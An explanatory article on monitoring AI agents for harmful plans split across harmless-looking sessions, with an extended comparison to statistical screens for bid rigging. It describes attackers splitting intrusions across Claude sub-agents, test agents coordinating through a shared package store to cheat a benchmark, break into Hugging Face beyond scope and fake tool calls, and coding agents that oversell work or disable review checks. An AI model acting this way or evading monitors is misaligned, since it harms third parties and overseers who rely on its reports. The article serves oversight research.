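# Detecting AI misbehavior that is split across many harmless-looking episodes

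## How a harmful plan can be split into harmless-looking parts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions on a computer, such as running code, reading files or sending requests. Companies that run agents usually watch them with monitors, which are classifiers or other language models that read what an agent did and score how suspicious it looks. Most monitors read one session at a time. A human user or the AI itself can exploit this to cause harm by dividing the work so that each session contains only an ordinary-looking piece. People who study AI oversight disagree about the remedy. Some would judge each session more skillfully, some would pool evidence across sessions, and others would focus on preventing such plans and getting participants to report them.

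### The basic terms

An episode is one bounded run of an agent with its own context, such as a bug fix from the first instruction to the last reply. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a company may run thousands of instances of the same model at once. A split plan is a harmful plan divided across episodes or instances into parts that each look harmless. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives an example in which an agent steals credentials over four sessions, each of which would be routine office work on its own. The agent lists some files in the first session, reads a configuration file in the second, summarizes what it found in the third, and sends a "report" to an outside address in the fourth.

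A per-episode monitor scores each episode without seeing any other. If it saw only the session with the summary, it would find routine clerical work. A cross-episode monitor combines evidence from several episodes, instances or accounts before it judges, so it could read all four sessions in order. To do that, it needs linking, which means working out which episodes belong together by user, account, topic or shared files. For example, two accounts can be linked if they keep uploading to the same outside folder.

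Four numbers describe how well any monitor does, and an invented example shows how they hang together. Suppose a company runs 100,000 episodes in a week, and 100 of them belong to harmful plans. The base rate, the share of all cases that are guilty before any test, is 0.1 percent. Suppose the monitor flags 80 of the 100 guilty episodes. Its recall, the share of guilty cases it flags, is 80 percent. Suppose it also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent cases it flags, is 1 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are guilty, here 80 out of 1,079, or about 7 percent. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

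precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Because misbehavior is rare, more than nine in ten of the files a monitor flags for review can be innocent, even if the monitor scores well on two of these measures.

Splitting a plan lowers the monitor's recall. If every part looks exactly like ordinary work, the monitor flags the parts as often as it flags ordinary work, so recall drops to the false positive rate. In the example, the monitor would then catch about one episode of misbehavior in the week, along with the same 999 false alarms. Precision would equal the base rate, so a flagged episode would be no more likely to be misbehavior than any other episode. Real plans usually fall short of this limiting case because some part looks at least a little odd, though how odd varies a good deal among the known cases.

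### Who does the splitting

When a human user splits a task across an agent's sessions, only the human needs to know the plan, so even a well-behaved model can carry out every part. Azarafrooz describes attackers who ask hundreds of innocent questions and use the replies to piece together a company's staff chart or database layout. They combine the information outside the company's systems, so no system there contains the full result. Most experiments so far, including Azarafrooz's, study outside attackers of this kind.

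Unlike a human, an agent that divides its own plan needs a way to pass instructions to later episodes, because a new episode normally starts with an empty context. It could use memory, if the operator has given it a store of notes that persists between sessions. Shared files can also carry instructions, even if nobody intended them to. Azarafrooz points out that a database row, a file in a common folder, a queue of scheduled jobs or a setting that the next agent reads will all carry information forward, often with no record of which prompt produced it. For example, a secret can be stored under its own name, reworded as neutral prose in a weekly digest, and sent out as an attachment one session later. Azarafrooz has outside attackers in mind, but an agent could use the same channels for a plan of its own.

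Agents may also find or create a way to send each other messages, or they might coordinate without communicating at all. Instances of one model tend to reason alike in similar situations, so each might independently make the same choice and do its share, trusting the others to do theirs. Without contact, they cannot share new information, such as a password that one instance discovered an hour ago. But this kind of coordination is harder to oversee because it leaves only the actions themselves to examine, with no shared memory, files or messages to log, search or cut off.

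### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of its programming agent, Claude Code. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Human users split the task in this case, and nobody has suggested that Claude had a plan of its own.

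The human operators chose the targets. Their software, built around Claude Code, split each intrusion into discrete technical jobs and assigned them to separate Claude sub-agents. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation," according to Anthropic. The software also tracked the attack's progress, controlled when it moved to the next phase, and gathered the results from many sessions. Claude also kept working context over several days and wrote structured files on its findings, which let the operators resume after an interruption or hand the work to another team. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per target.

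Besides splitting up the work, the operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, which gave an innocent explanation for a job that might otherwise have looked odd. We can't tell from this case how well the splitting would have worked without the lie.

Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection." At the peak, the group sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second. Over the following ten days, investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them, using Claude to analyze the data. The company does not explain how it decided which sessions and accounts belonged together. It mentions tempo, request volume and patterns of activity, but as evidence that the AI was doing most of the work by itself.

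A team of specialists could therefore link the sessions once something had alerted them. It is less clear whether software could do this routinely, before any alert. Anthropic's follow-up work suggests that it did not consider the problem solved. The company said it was prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks and developing new techniques for investigating distributed ones. An attacker who made only a few requests a day might never have triggered the same alert.

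### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

The second case involves no malicious human. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found one another, organized themselves, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The same month, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation.

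OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw in a target program to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. About 95 percent of those that later joined the attack were instances of an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

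The sandboxes shared one service, a store of software packages called Artifactory. Agents discovered that they could create folders in it and that other agents could read the folders' names. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task created a folder whose name was a plea for help. METR found that by July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 had gone on to join the attack.

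The agents wanted to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flags, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags. They hoped that material held by Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal files. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and by the afternoon a third was running its own commands on Hugging Face's machines. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board when the attack began, and over 90 percent of them joined in.

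Nearly every way of carrying a plan forward appeared in those few days. The agent that had started the board was running short of budget when a newcomer with the same task and far more budget introduced itself, so it sent the newcomer a compressed file of its notes. The successor then issued hundreds of assignments, and METR found that nine of thirty randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Other agents set scripts to send information to the board after their own runs had ended. Some agents may also have arrived at the same ideas without contact. On July 9 one agent made itself a personal mailbox folder, which nobody used. About five hours later a different agent did the same, and METR judges that it had not seen the earlier mailbox. Agents also understood messages that seemed far too terse for a stranger to follow. METR suggests this may be because they were copies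 of similar models doing similar work. Two similar mailboxes are far from evidence of a shared plot, but a plot without messages would need that sort of convergence.

### What the monitoring saw and missed

OpenAI's systems raised alarms well before the attack. On June 27 a security tool detected a port sweep (a probe for open connections on many machines) inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, an earlier one than the board that appeared on July 8. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic took Artifactory down, and an investigation on July 5 found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the route they had used, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders in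 charge of incident response did not yet understand at that point that a message board existed or what the traffic on it meant.

The alert that triggered the full response came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, when a tool detected unusual calls to an identity service. All of these alarms concerned machines and networks. OpenAI also had monitors for its models' written reasoning, but it used them mainly on its own staff's use of coding agents and much less on research runs, so the agents' reasoning was recorded throughout but mostly not read at the time.

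Hugging Face, the company under attack, had less evidence to examine but noticed the attack sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a pipeline in which a language model separates security signals from daily noise, and adds that "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise." Analysis agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Both steps relied on pooled evidence, but the events came from the company's own servers, and it had no access to the agents' episodes.

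OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations within a day by matching details that appeared in both, which neither company could have done from its own records alone. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left on an outside storage account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

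### Did the single episodes look harmless?

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then went ahead because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans, and found that no agent tried to alert a human.

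OpenAI's later tests support the same conclusion. Its customers can switch on a reviewer model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI also says its current monitors of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI, whose monitoring had failed, got both results by testing on an incident it already understood, and it gives no false positive rate for either. Still, the results fit what METR read in the transcripts. The overseers' main trouble in July was that they were not reading the episodes and did not act on their other alarms.

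Some pieces were harder to judge on their own. OpenAI describes one agent that only listed and read four files in a public Hugging Face dataset, which looks like an ordinary act, but the files contained data that other agents had taken from compromised servers. Another agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labeled it "isolated diagnostics." The AI model METR used to analyze that transcript did not say explicitly that the change was malicious. A second analysis agent reviewed the episode for METR and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR had to rely heavily on such analysis because of the volume of text, and the analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

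Agents can also falsify their transcripts, which a per-episode monitor relies on to detect misbehavior. METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found at least 96 with faked tool calls, where the command or result shown differed from the real one. All the fakes it found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up stayed visible. METR acknowledges that subtler fakes would have been harder to find.

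The July incident was therefore a harmful plan spread over many instances, but only some of its parts looked harmless by themselves. The agents divided the labor to get more done, and there was little in their reasoning about concealment from human overseers. A model that did care about concealment would leave a different record, but this report has no confirmed case of that kind to study. The other large swarm reported that summer is not one either. Its agents posted about 18,000 times on a German wiki, and OpenAI told Reuters that this activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analyzes the logs statistically.

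### Why bid rigging is a useful comparison

There are few AI cases to draw on, but investigators of bid rigging have faced the same difficulty for much longer. Bid rigging is an agreement among bidders on who will win a tender and at what price. Suppose a town invites offers to resurface a road, and three firms ask for $1.00 million, $1.06 million and $1.08 million. Each firm is free to ask its price, and each form is properly completed. If the firms agreed on the result beforehand, the two higher offers are cover bids, which are meant to lose and are submitted to make the tender look competitive. An official who studied any one bid would not find the offense, because it lies entirely in how the bids are related.

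Competition authorities and economists have built statistical screens for this problem, which test market data for patterns more likely under collusion than under honest competition. The screens have a track record, which includes flagging honest firms and missing cartels that learned to evade them. AI monitoring has no comparable track record yet.

The comparison is loose in some respects. An official knows which bids belong to the same tender, but an overseer of AI agents may have to work out which of a million episodes are related before testing them. Bids are also easier to compare, because they are all prices for the same work, while agents' episodes are long and unlike one another. However, an AI company can often read what its agents wrote while deciding what to do, whereas cartel investigators rarely get to hear firms agree on a price.

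## The case for judging each episode by itself

An AI company that can read what its agents wrote as they worked may not need to pool evidence across episodes. Supporters of per-episode monitoring expect almost every harmful plan to include at least one step that looks wrong by itself, which a good enough monitor will catch. A thief can research a company in one session and draft a fake email to its staff in another, but eventually an agent has to send the email, collect the staff's passwords, or log in with them.

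The agent's reasoning can make such a step much easier to recognize. In the July attack, agents wrote that Hugging Face's systems were outside their task, so a monitor could have flagged the attack from a single transcript. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Bengio, Bloom and colleagues (2025) argue that overseers should check written reasoning for intent to misbehave, though they concede that some misbehavior will go unnoticed. METR measured the benefit in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), where agents tried to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the monitors' catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning or because monitors already caught it very often from its actions.

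Reading an agent's reasoning helped monitors less when humans gave the agent openly harmful jobs, such as disabling a firewall. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that monitors judged such runs correctly only 77 percent of the time on average, and that reading the agent's reasoning brought modest gains. Summarizing the run in layers before judging it improved the monitors' performance by up to 13 percent.

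A per-episode flag points to a particular act, such as a command or a payment. A reviewer can open the transcript, read that line and judge it, and an accused user can dispute it. Customers also keep more privacy, because the company does not have to merge their histories into a standing record of everything they have done. Because the monitor does not need to link sessions, an attacker gains nothing by opening a new account for each one.

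### Scoring a conversation as it grows

Even within one episode, a monitor has to combine evidence, because a user can give an agent a harmful task in small pieces. In June 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight sequential monitor to catch this. After each new user message or tool result, a language model reads all of them so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. It does not read the agent's replies.

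In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this design against several others. They used 582 harmful tasks that Chen's team had already divided into innocent-looking requests, usually about seven per task, and 583 benign counterparts. A language model played the agent and its tools, so the experiment concerns human users who split a task, and all the pieces arrive in one conversation. Most of the monitors rate how suspicious messages are from 1 to 10 and raise a flag the first time a score reaches a set threshold.

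The benchmark also records when the flag comes. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes with the tool call that completes the whole goal. In one conversation, the agent drafts a fake security email at message 14 and commits to sending it to a company's employees at message 25. It then collects their passwords, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68, which excludes a flag at message 1, when the user had done nothing yet, and one at message 71, after the data had been sent.

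The table gives results for monitors built on Gemma 4, an open-weight model, with thresholds set to flag at most 10 percent of innocent conversations. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation above a random innocent one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
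| The agent's current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotes that another model picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Chen's original prompt produced results similar to those in the second row, with a recall of 94 percent and 14 percent of first flags inside the window. The figures in the last column are all somewhat inflated because the team chose its thresholds on the same conversations it scored. When the team fixed the thresholds beforehand, the figures fell by about 12 points on average.

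The first row is good evidence for the per-episode view. Although each request looked innocent, the agent's side of the conversation usually contained a message that revealed the task without any context. However, the model playing the agent knew the harmful goal and may have written more revealing messages than a real agent would. Pramod and colleagues reran 50 conversations without telling the model the goal, and the second monitor in the table flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before. But in 34 of those 40, the monitor first flagged one of the user's messages, which had not changed, so the rerun provides little evidence about whether the agent's messages became less revealing.

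A false positive rate of 10 percent is also far too high for most companies. In the earlier invented example, with 100 guilty episodes among 100,000, a monitor with that rate and 96 percent recall would flag 96 guilty episodes and about 9,990 innocent ones.

### The cost of an early flag

Most of the flags that missed the harm window came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Stopping an agent during preparation can prevent a crime, but it will also stop people whose preparation leads nowhere. To test this, Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed them so that the agent refuses to take the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies. A company might want to know about such users anyway, but these flags don't identify a harmful act, which was one of the main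 reasons to judge each episode by itself.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on whose conduct it judges. The benchmark includes a second kind of attack, prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains a hidden instruction that the agent follows. The monitor that judged the tasks together scored an AUC of 0.52 on these attacks, while the one that judged the agent's latest action scored 0.985. An agent with a harmful plan of its own would probably look more like the injection case, since its user would have asked for nothing wrong. Monitors designed to catch malicious users may therefore do badly against such an agent.

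### Keeping a ledger of facts

Monitors also get worse as transcripts get longer. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends and then pays them. They inserted violations into some transcripts and padded them with harmless searches, the longest to more than 50,000 tokens (word fragments). The monitor scored each transcript from 1 to 5, and they measured the suspicion gap, which is the average score of the malicious transcripts minus that of matching innocent ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap shrank to almost zero in the longest transcripts because the monitor gave innocent transcripts high scores too.

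Yang and colleagues then divided the work between two models. The first reads the transcript and writes a ledger, a short list of relevant facts such as who received which payment. The second receives only the ledger and scores it against the safety rules. This division restored a gap of more than 1.5 for most types of violation, even in the longest transcripts.

One of those types is a small split plan inside a single episode. Instead of one forbidden transfer of $9,500, the agent makes three transfers of $3,100 with harmless messages in between. Claude Haiku 4.5, reading whole transcripts, often refused to judge these cases, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. Asking for a neutral ledger first avoided the refusals, but the ledger was sometimes so neutral that the second model saw nothing wrong with three ordinary payments. Yang and colleagues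 also gave the ledger writers separate instructions for each type of violation, an advantage that a real overseer may lack.

In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage. Their writer keeps a ledger of what an agent did, without knowing which rules will matter, and a reader later checks the ledger against each new rule. They tested this on 900 transcripts, some from agents that had carried out a hidden side task. A small model reading ledgers was at least as accurate as the same model reading full transcripts on all eight sets of rules, and significantly more accurate on four. For rules that required combining several facts in the hidden-task transcripts, the small model's AUC was 0.78 with ledgers and 0.71 with full transcripts. A larger model reading full transcripts also scored 0.71. Most of the gain came from a single rule, which forbade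 emailing anyone the user had not mentioned.

Checking eight rules took about a fifth as many tokens with a ledger as with full transcripts, though checking only one rule took slightly more. The ledgers omitted evidence found in long tool outputs and in the contents of messages. In another set of transcripts, the larger model did better with the full text on rules that required counting orders or adding up amounts, which a monitor also has to do when an agent divides one large payment into several small ones.

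TRACE, a monitor from June 2026, also breaks the reading of an episode into stages, in a loop of triage, inspection and judgment.

### What single sessions show in practice

The best evidence on real work comes from Transluce, an AI research organization. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. The study looked for two kinds of misconduct by the agents. In "overselling," the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. In "monitor evasion," it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission.

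Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed written rubric. When it rated a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the strongest defense of the agent it could, then decided whether the verdict should stand. Conduct counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. In SWE-chat, 1.9 percent of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8 percent contained severe overselling. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 percent, so the headline figure of about 2 percent depends heavily on whose sessions are judged.

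In one of the severe cases, a reviewer can see the misbehavior from a single transcript. A code repository required an approving review and a passing test before anyone could merge a change. The agent switched off both requirements, merged its own code, and switched them back on, telling the user only that it was merging. The change then went live automatically.

Other questions were harder to answer from the transcripts. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the judges could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code. Omissions, such as never launching a required review, were harder to spot than false statements because the judges had to check the whole transcript to see that something was missing. Some users also seemed content to let their agents ignore the rules.

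Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, possibly because that user's sessions included explicit review rules that the agents could break. A judge reading one session at a time could not have noticed this concentration, which affects how to interpret the 1.9 percent figure. The study rated a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove misconduct, so its rates also exclude any plan visible only across sessions. Zhang mostly found overeager agents cutting corners, and was not looking for split plans.

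### Plans with no revealing step

All of these methods fail if no single episode contains a revealing step, however good the monitor is. Pramod and colleagues describe how this could happen when one agent, the orchestrator, gives each piece of a harmful task to a different sub-agent. A monitor that reads each sub-agent's transcript separately then has no more context than one that reads a single message at a time. They suggest monitoring the orchestrator, whose transcript contains every piece. This is sensible when the company can see the orchestrator, but a human orchestrator who keeps the plan in their head leaves no such transcript.

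Defenders of per-episode monitoring can reply that it is hard to split a harmful task so that every part looks harmless. Many harms end in an act that is difficult to disguise, such as logging in with someone else's password. An agent dividing its own plan must also pass instructions to later episodes, and those instructions may reveal the plan. Each additional part also gives the monitor another chance to catch the agent. If a monitor has an independent 10 percent chance of flagging each of seven parts, it has about a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of flagging at least one. A flag helps only if the reviewer, who sees just one slightly odd episode, takes it seriously.

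We cannot use the benchmark to estimate how common complete splits are, because every harmful conversation in it includes an act that accomplishes the goal. Overseers also cannot count on the agent's reasoning to reveal such splits. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Visible reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps and are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to.

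## The case for pooling evidence: how statistical screens for bid rigging work

Even when every episode of a plan looks innocent, an overseer can check whether the episodes fit together in a way that unrelated work would not. Competition authorities have checked tenders this way for decades. Their evidence concerns conspirators at firms rather than AI agents or users who split a task among them. But it comes from real conspiracies, and investigators have sometimes seized the conspirators' notes, which show how they rigged the bids.

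### How a bidding cartel works

The members of a cartel have to agree on who will win each tender. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Urteil vom 24. November 2025* (2025), an appeal judgment of the Swiss federal administrative court, describes how eight road-building firms did this in and around See-Gaster, a district in the canton of St. Gallen. The firms met every two to four weeks. Before each meeting, one of them sent round a list of coming projects, and each firm marked its interest with one or two stars. The firm that wanted a project most then arranged its "protection" with the others separately, so the list never showed who was supposed to win. The eight could also release a project and compete for it. One firm, Hagedorn, kept its own record, marking protected projects S and partly protected ones TS. Projects were partly protected when the cartel knew that an outsider would bid.

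The losers also need to know what to bid. In a demolition cartel that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined in 2023, the chosen winner sent them its price. The CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) quotes one firm that gave a rival its pricing document and told it to "go some 8% to 10% above this" and to offer a longer schedule. The firm told another rival to go 10% to 12% above. Cover bids can also stop a buyer from cancelling a tender for lack of bids, which is why builders in the Engadin, a Swiss valley, submitted them, according to the law firm Bär & Karrer's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court confirms that Swiss Act on Cartels also captures…* (2026).

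A firm that agrees to lose gives up work and will want something in return. Five of the ten demolition firms joined deals in which the winner was to compensate the losers, in one case with more than £500,000. Some of the firms wrote false invoices to hide the payments. Colluding firms can also take turns winning, which economists call bid rotation, so that a firm that submits a cover bid today wins a later contract.

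Each of these practices changes the pattern of bids or of what happens after the bidding. The agreed winner may not be the firm with the lowest costs. A loser bases its cover bid on the winner's price instead of its own costs, so the two bids are no longer independent. Rotation can spread wins across the cartel's members more evenly than their costs would, and side payments may take the form of subcontracts from winners to losers. The CMA points out that such patterns may show up only across many tenders, buyers and years.

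### Likely markets and actual collusion

Structural screens identify markets where a cartel could easily form, while other screens identify markets where one seems to be operating. *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations*, a 2022 OECD background note, lists the conditions that structural screens measure, including few competitors, high barriers to new firms, frequent tenders, steady demand and products that hardly differ. Authorities use these screens to decide which markets to examine. The screens cannot single out any firm for suspicion, because honest road builders work under the same conditions as dishonest ones.

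Behavioral screens use evidence of what firms did, such as their bids, prices and market shares. For instance, an authority might look for bidders who withdraw unexpectedly, or for winners who keep subcontracting work to the firms they beat. The distinction between structural and behavioral screens also applies to AI. In OpenAI's cyber tests in July, thousands of agents, many with impossible tasks, could all write to the same package store. A structural screen would have flagged those conditions, while a behavioral screen would have examined what the agents wrote there.

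The rest of this section covers behavioral screens, which differ mainly in how much an authority must know about the firms to use them.

### Do the bids follow costs?

An honest bid depends on the bidder's costs. A firm with idle machines near the site can bid low, while a distant firm with a full order book has to ask for more. In *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (1993), Robert Porter and Douglas Zona used this to study highway contracts on Long Island, New York, where a prosecution had already shown which firms to suspect. They modeled firm *i*'s bid *bᵢ* in a tender as

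log *bᵢ* = *α* + *βxᵢ* + *εᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* stands for measures of the firm's costs, *α* covers whatever affects all bidders on that job, and *εᵢ* is what remains unexplained. Under a standard assumption about *ε*, and with *β* suitably scaled, the chance that firm *i* submits the lowest bid is

exp(−*βxᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(−*βxⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all bidders. The same formula, applied to the firms that remain once the winner has dropped out, gives the chance that a particular firm comes second, and so on down the ranking.

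Porter and Zona could therefore estimate *β* twice, once from who won and once from the order of the losing bids. If everyone bids honestly, the two estimates should agree, because costs drive the whole ranking. They did agree for firms outside the suspected cartel. Among the suspects, costs helped to explain the lowest bid but not the order of the higher ones. Apparently, the cartel chose winners partly by cost, and the losers then submitted bids unrelated to their own costs.

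Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed two further tests in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (2003). Both start from an equation that predicts each firm's bid from cost data:

*bᵢₜ* = *aᵢ* + *βᵢxᵢₜ* + *εᵢₜ*,

where *t* is the tender and *βᵢ* measures how strongly firm *i* reacts to costs. One test is for conditional independence, which means that the unexplained parts of two firms' bids should be unrelated:

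corr(*εᵢₜ*, *εⱼₜ*) = 0.

Suppose two firms both bid well above what their costs predict on the same jobs, and both bid near the prediction on the others. Knowing one firm's surprise then helps to predict the other's, which should not happen if each worked out its price alone from the costs in the equation. The other test is for exchangeability, which requires all firms to react to costs in the same way:

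*βᵢ* = *βⱼ* for every pair of firms.

For example, an extra ten kilometers to the site should raise every honest firm's bid by about the same amount. A firm that copies its bid from a rival's document has no reason to add anything for its own distance.

These tests closely address the legal question of whether the firms set their prices independently. But they need a lot of data about each firm, such as its capacity, its current workload and the distance from its yard to each site. Asking firms for these details would alert them, and a cartel could then destroy the evidence. The tests also missed many pairs of colluding firms when David Imhof, an economist at the Swiss competition authority, tried them on a known cartel.

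### The spread of the bids

Other screens need only the bids. The best known is the variance screen, which flags prices that vary unusually little. It uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean:

CV = *s* / *b̄*.

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean lets an authority compare bidding on a small repair with bidding on a large road. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006), Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues examined a cartel that had rigged bids to supply frozen fish in the United States. After the cartel collapsed, the price of frozen perch fell by 16 percent on average, and its standard deviation rose by more than 250 percent.

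Not every cartel shows this pattern. Prices varied less while a cartel controlled the market for lysine, an animal feed additive, but researchers could not confirm the same for a citric acid cartel. Economists also disagree about why collusion should steady prices. In one model, cartel members keep prices rigid because adjusting them would require sharing their true costs, which each member has a reason to lie about. In another, the cartel avoids sudden price changes that might make buyers suspicious. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017), in *Screening for Bid-rigging*, find neither account wholly convincing. Both models concern prices over time, whereas the Swiss authority measures how much bids vary within one tender. Cover bids offer a simpler explanation for low variation within a tender.

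Swiss investigators had noticed that in rigged tenders the losing bids sat close together, with a wide gap below them. Imhof and colleagues turned this into a screen called the relative distance:

RD = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids.

The table works out both screens for two invented tenders for the same job.

| | Competitive tender | Rigged tender |
|---|---|---|
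| Bids | 100, 104, 109, 115, 122 | 120, 126, 127, 128, 129 |
| Mean | 110 | 126 |
| Standard deviation of all bids | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Coefficient of variation | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 4 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of the losing bids | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Relative distance | 0.5 | 4.6 |

In the competitive tender, the spread of the five bids reflects the spread of the firms' costs. In the rigged one, the agreed winner bids 120 and tells the other four to stay above it, which takes no calculation. They want to be sure of losing without seeming expensive to an official who will invite bids again next year, so their bids fall in a narrow range. That lowers the coefficient of variation. It also raises the relative distance, because the gap between the winning bid and the losing bids is large compared with the spread among the losing bids.

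The cartel leaves a gap between the winning bid and the next one because a buyer may weigh quality or environmental impact as well as price, and might choose a different firm if the bids were too close. Witnesses in Swiss cases said that cartels usually kept the winning bid 3 to 5 percent below the next one. In the example the gap is 5 percent. The buyer pays 120 instead of 100 and has no way of noticing, because nobody submitted the bid of 100 and a price of 126 or 128 looks ordinary beside the rest.

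### From a screen to a raid in Switzerland

The Swiss Competition Commission (COMCO) used to depend on whistleblowers, complaints and cartel members who confessed. In 2008 it began to develop a screen that would work without their help. Imhof and colleagues tried it on road contracts from the canton of St. Gallen, with no prior information about any collusion. The canton's published statistics named only the winners, so the team obtained the losing bids from the official records of bid openings. The resulting data covered 282 tenders from 2004 to 2010, with 1,491 bids from 138 firms.

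The team first plotted the coefficient of variation and the relative distance for all 282 tenders by date, but no period stood out. A cartel that controls a whole market should produce a visible break when it forms or collapses, but honest bids can hide a cartel that involves only some firms or contracts. The team therefore looked for a smaller group.

They first picked out tenders that had both a low coefficient of variation and a high relative distance. They based the cut-offs on cartels that COMCO had already exposed. In the canton of Ticino, where all the road builders had colluded and met weekly, the coefficient averaged 3 percent during the cartel and 9.8 percent after it broke down. In a looser cartel in the canton of Aargau, it averaged 6 percent. With cut-offs of 6 percent for the coefficient and 1 for the relative distance, the screen flagged 80 tenders, or 28 percent of the total.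 With the strictest cut-offs, 3 percent and 1.3, it flagged 38. Under every setting, the same 17 firms had bid in at least a tenth of the flagged tenders.

Next they counted how often each pair of the 17 firms had bid in the same flagged tenders. Many pairs had rarely or never done so, which made a single cartel of 17 unlikely. But some firms nearly always bid together. For example, one had bid in 17 flagged tenders, and another had bid in 16 of those. The team repeatedly dropped firms that seldom bid alongside the rest, which left two clusters. They pursued the one with the stronger pattern, a group of six firms.

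Most of the six firms' flagged bids were in one region, partly cut off from the rest of the canton by hills. The group won 19 of the 21 flagged tenders there.

Finally, they looked for rotation. They rescaled every bid in a tender to lie between 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest:

(*b* − *b*ₘᵢₙ) / (*b*ₘₐₓ − *b*ₘᵢₙ).

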